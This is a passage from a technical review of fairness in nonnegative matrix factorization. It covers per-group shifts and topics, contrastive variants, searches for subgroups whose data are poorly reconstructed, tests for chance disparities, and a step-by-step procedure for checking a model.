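sum over groups of ‖X_g − 1v_gᵀ − W_g H‖²

Here 1 is a column of ones, so the method adds the same row v_g, called a *shift*, to the reconstruction of every member of the group. All entries of v_g, W_g and H must be nonnegative. The method is equivalent to standard NMF with one extra topic per group, with its weight fixed at 1 for the group's members and 0 for everyone else. Chapman and colleagues use this equivalence to adapt the multiplicative updates and show that they never increase the error.

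A shift can absorb whatever all the members of a group have in common. In Example 2, everyone in group B has the record (0.8, 0.6), so using that record as B's shift reduces B's error from 56% to zero. A group's average record is always an allowed shift, so with the best shift and weights, the group's error is never higher than if the model described every member by that average. This holds for a group of any size, because each shift appears only in its own group's part of the objective.

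A group's shift cannot represent differences between its members. In Example 1, half of group B has feature 4 and half has feature 5. If all three shared topics are used to fit group A, B's best shift is half of each feature. This lowers B's error from 100% to 71%, but everyone in B gets the same reconstruction, which matches none of them. The shared topics are still chosen to minimise the total squared error, so large groups have the same advantage in determining them as before.

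An experiment by Chapman and colleagues with images of handwritten digits shows a similar limit. One group had 100 ones and 100 twos, and the other had 100 different twos and 100 threes. They expected the shifts to capture the ones and threes, and the five shared topics to capture the twos. The first shift resembled a one, but the second resembled only parts of a three, and one shared topic also resembled a three. A complete three would have been a poor shift because the method adds a group's shift to every image in that group, including the twos.

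Chapman and colleagues also tried the method on 20 Newsgroups, treating each newsgroup as its own group. The top words in the shift for the car newsgroup were "driving", "v6" and "transmission", so the shifts can be easy to interpret. But they do not compare each group's error with its error under standard NMF, so the experiments do not show how much excess loss a shift removes. *Stratified Non-Negative Tensor Factorization* (Sietsema, Vural and colleagues, 2024) extends the method to tables with more than two dimensions.

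Groups whose members differ from one another need topics of their own. Biologists often use LIGER, a program that combines datasets on single cells, for this purpose. It gives each group an adjusted version of every shared topic by minimising

sum over groups of ( ‖X_g − W_g(H + V_g)‖² + λ‖W_g V_g‖² )

V_g holds the group's adjustments, which are also nonnegative, and λ sets the penalty for using them. With λ at zero, each group can have a completely separate dictionary. With a very large λ, the adjustments vanish and the method becomes standard NMF. For Example 2 with one topic, the best models have these errors:

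| λ | Relative error, A | Relative error, B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 1.25 | 3% | 32% |
| 5 | 4% | 47% |
| Very large | 5% | 56% |

The two middle values come from *Notch signaling blockade links transcriptome heterogeneity in quiescent neural stem cells*, which used λ = 1.25 with 18 topics for resting stem cells and λ = 5 with 8 topics for active ones, after trying a range of settings. To check that they had not merged the datasets too much, the researchers used clusters of cells that they could already identify reliably. An analyst without such clusters would find λ harder to choose.

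Group-specific topics may not fully solve the problem of unequal sizes. *A transcriptomic and epigenomic cell atlas of the mouse primary motor cortex* used LIGER to combine several kinds of measurement. The datasets fitted together better when the researchers left the DNA methylation data out of learning the shared topics and fitted its weights afterwards. They suggest two possible reasons, the "massive size imbalance" between the datasets and methylation's inverse relationship to the other measurements, but did not separate their effects.

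Other methods suit more specific needs:

- Kriebel and Welch (2022), in *UINMF performs mosaic integration of single-cell multi-omic datasets using nonnegative matrix factorization*, add a further set of patterns for features that only some datasets contain. This could help when a clinic asks some groups questions that it does not ask others.
- Hansen and colleagues keep one dictionary but estimate which topics are present in each tumour, and let characteristics such as age affect the probabilities. Their model can also start with known signatures, so a small group's pattern can have a topic even if the new data alone would not justify one.
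- *Personalized PCA* (2022) separates shared patterns from group-specific ones for PCA, with a proof that the estimates approach the correct patterns as the amount of data grows.

Li, Yang and Li (2026), in *Disentangling Shared and Target-Enriched Topics via Background-Contrastive Non-negative Matrix Factorization*, go further and suppress the shared patterns. Their objective is the error on a target dataset minus α times the error on a background dataset, so it favours topics that fit the target well and the background badly. In one test, the target was protein measurements from mice given electric shocks, some of which had a mouse version of Down syndrome, and the background was measurements from unshocked mice. Clusters based on standard NMF barely matched the genotype, scoring 0.11 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is a perfect match. Clusters based on the new method scored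 0.79. Because the method is designed to fit the background badly, it cannot replace a shared model, but it could help an analyst find topics that a shared model lacks.

### When the groups are unknown

Even with complete labels, checking one attribute at a time can miss a badly reconstructed group. Suppose 450 young men and 450 old women have pattern 1, while 50 young women and 50 old men have pattern 2, which has no features in common with it. Every record has an energy of 1, and the model's only topic fits pattern 1. Men, women, young people and old people all have an error of 32%. All four also have an excess loss of zero, because a separate one-topic model for any of them would also fit pattern 1. Yet the model reconstructs none of the young women's or old men's data, which a single topic of their own would reproduce exactly.

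When there are no labels, the analyst could try two untested ideas from Kassab and colleagues: clustering people by their topic weights or grouping them by error. Clustering by weights can separate people only if the existing topics already distinguish them. Kassab and colleagues sensibly propose hiding known labels and testing whether the learned groups improve fairness for the real ones.

KM and Jain (2026), in *Identifying Representational Biases in Datasets Using PCA*, split a dataset into two groups, looking for the split with the largest gap in average excess loss. Their algorithm starts from two random sets of people, assigns everyone else to one of them, then moves people between the groups whenever a move widens the gap. They tested it on 2,000 student records with 36 features, using nine patterns. It found groups of 1,258 and 742 students with average losses of 0.06 and 5.46, a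 gap of 5.40. Sorting the students by reconstruction error and splitting them in half gave a gap of 0.10.

That comparison supports the earlier doubt about grouping people by error, since people with high errors may have little else in common. But KM and Jain's exact figures are doubtful, and so is their finding that the larger group sometimes has the higher loss. For example, they report an average loss of 2.20 for 1,808 daytime students and 1.06 for 192 evening students.

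These figures cannot be excess losses as KM and Jain define them. They report that a fair version of PCA with the same number of patterns reduced both figures to 0.13. Excess losses could not both fall, because ordinary PCA already has the smallest total error, and therefore the smallest total excess loss, of any model of the same rank. Their algorithm probably measures the distance between a group's reconstruction in the shared model and its reconstruction in its own model. Two reconstructions can be far apart and equally accurate, as with the horizontal and vertical patterns for the evenly spread group in Samadi's second picture. Xu and colleagues' activity data are better evidence that a large group can lose more than a small one.

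The groups the search found were also unstable. KM and Jain ran it 30 times and compared the resulting groups using the Jaccard similarity, which is the number of students in both groups divided by the number in either. Most values were between 0.53 and 0.64, which they call "broadly consistent", but the larger groups from two unrelated random splits of the same sizes would score about 0.46. KM and Jain did not test whether the disparity recurred in students left out of the search.

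### Disparities that arise by chance

Anyone who searches enough ways of dividing a population will find one with a large gap, even if the population has no real groups. Checking only known attributes reduces the problem but does not remove it. Ten yes-or-no attributes, taken two at a time, define 180 subgroups. If each check had a 5% chance of a false alarm, about nine subgroups would appear disadvantaged even if none were.

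For groups chosen in advance, the analyst can compare a group's excess loss with that of random groups of the same size. For the "Sale" newsgroup, the analyst would repeatedly draw 78 documents from all 1,500 and calculate their excess loss. The shared model stays the same, so only the standalone models need fitting. If the excess loss for "Sale" is much larger than for almost all the random groups, its small size alone does not explain the loss. To check many groups at once, the analyst can shuffle all the labels repeatedly, record the largest excess loss after each shuffle, and compare those values with the largest excess loss under the original labels.

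When an analyst finds a group by searching the data, the group's excess loss needs to be measured on new data. The analyst can run the search on half of the people, describe the resulting group by a rule such as "evening students with unpaid fees", and measure the excess loss of the people in the other half who fit the rule. A list of names would not be enough, because it would not identify the group's members in the second half.

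### A procedure for checking a model

1. Report every group's relative error next to the overall error, and state whether the features were rescaled. Include combinations of attributes that have enough people.
2. Repeat the shared fit from at least ten random starts and report the range of each group's error.
3. Fit each group alone with the same number of topics and starts, and use the lowest error to calculate its excess loss.
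4. Measure the excess loss on people left out of the fit. If a group is too small for this, compare it with random groups of the same size.
5. Repeat the analysis with more and fewer topics, and with and without rescaling. Xue, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *Robust discovery of mutational signatures using power posteriors*, warn that even small departures from the assumptions of NMF can badly affect its results, so a disparity that appears at only one setting is weak evidence.
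6. Use the results to choose a model:

| Finding | Reasonable choice |
|---|---|
| The excess loss is no larger than for random groups, or disappears on new people | Keep the shared model |
| The group's error is high even in its own model | Add topics or improve the data, since a separate model will not help much |
| A few more topics remove the excess loss | Raise the rank |
| The group differs mainly by a constant offset | Add a shift for each group |
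| The group has several patterns of its own as well as shared ones | Add group-specific topics |
| The groups have little in common and enough people each | Fit separate models |
| Users need one short list of topics for everyone | Use group weights or a min-max objective, and report whose error rises |
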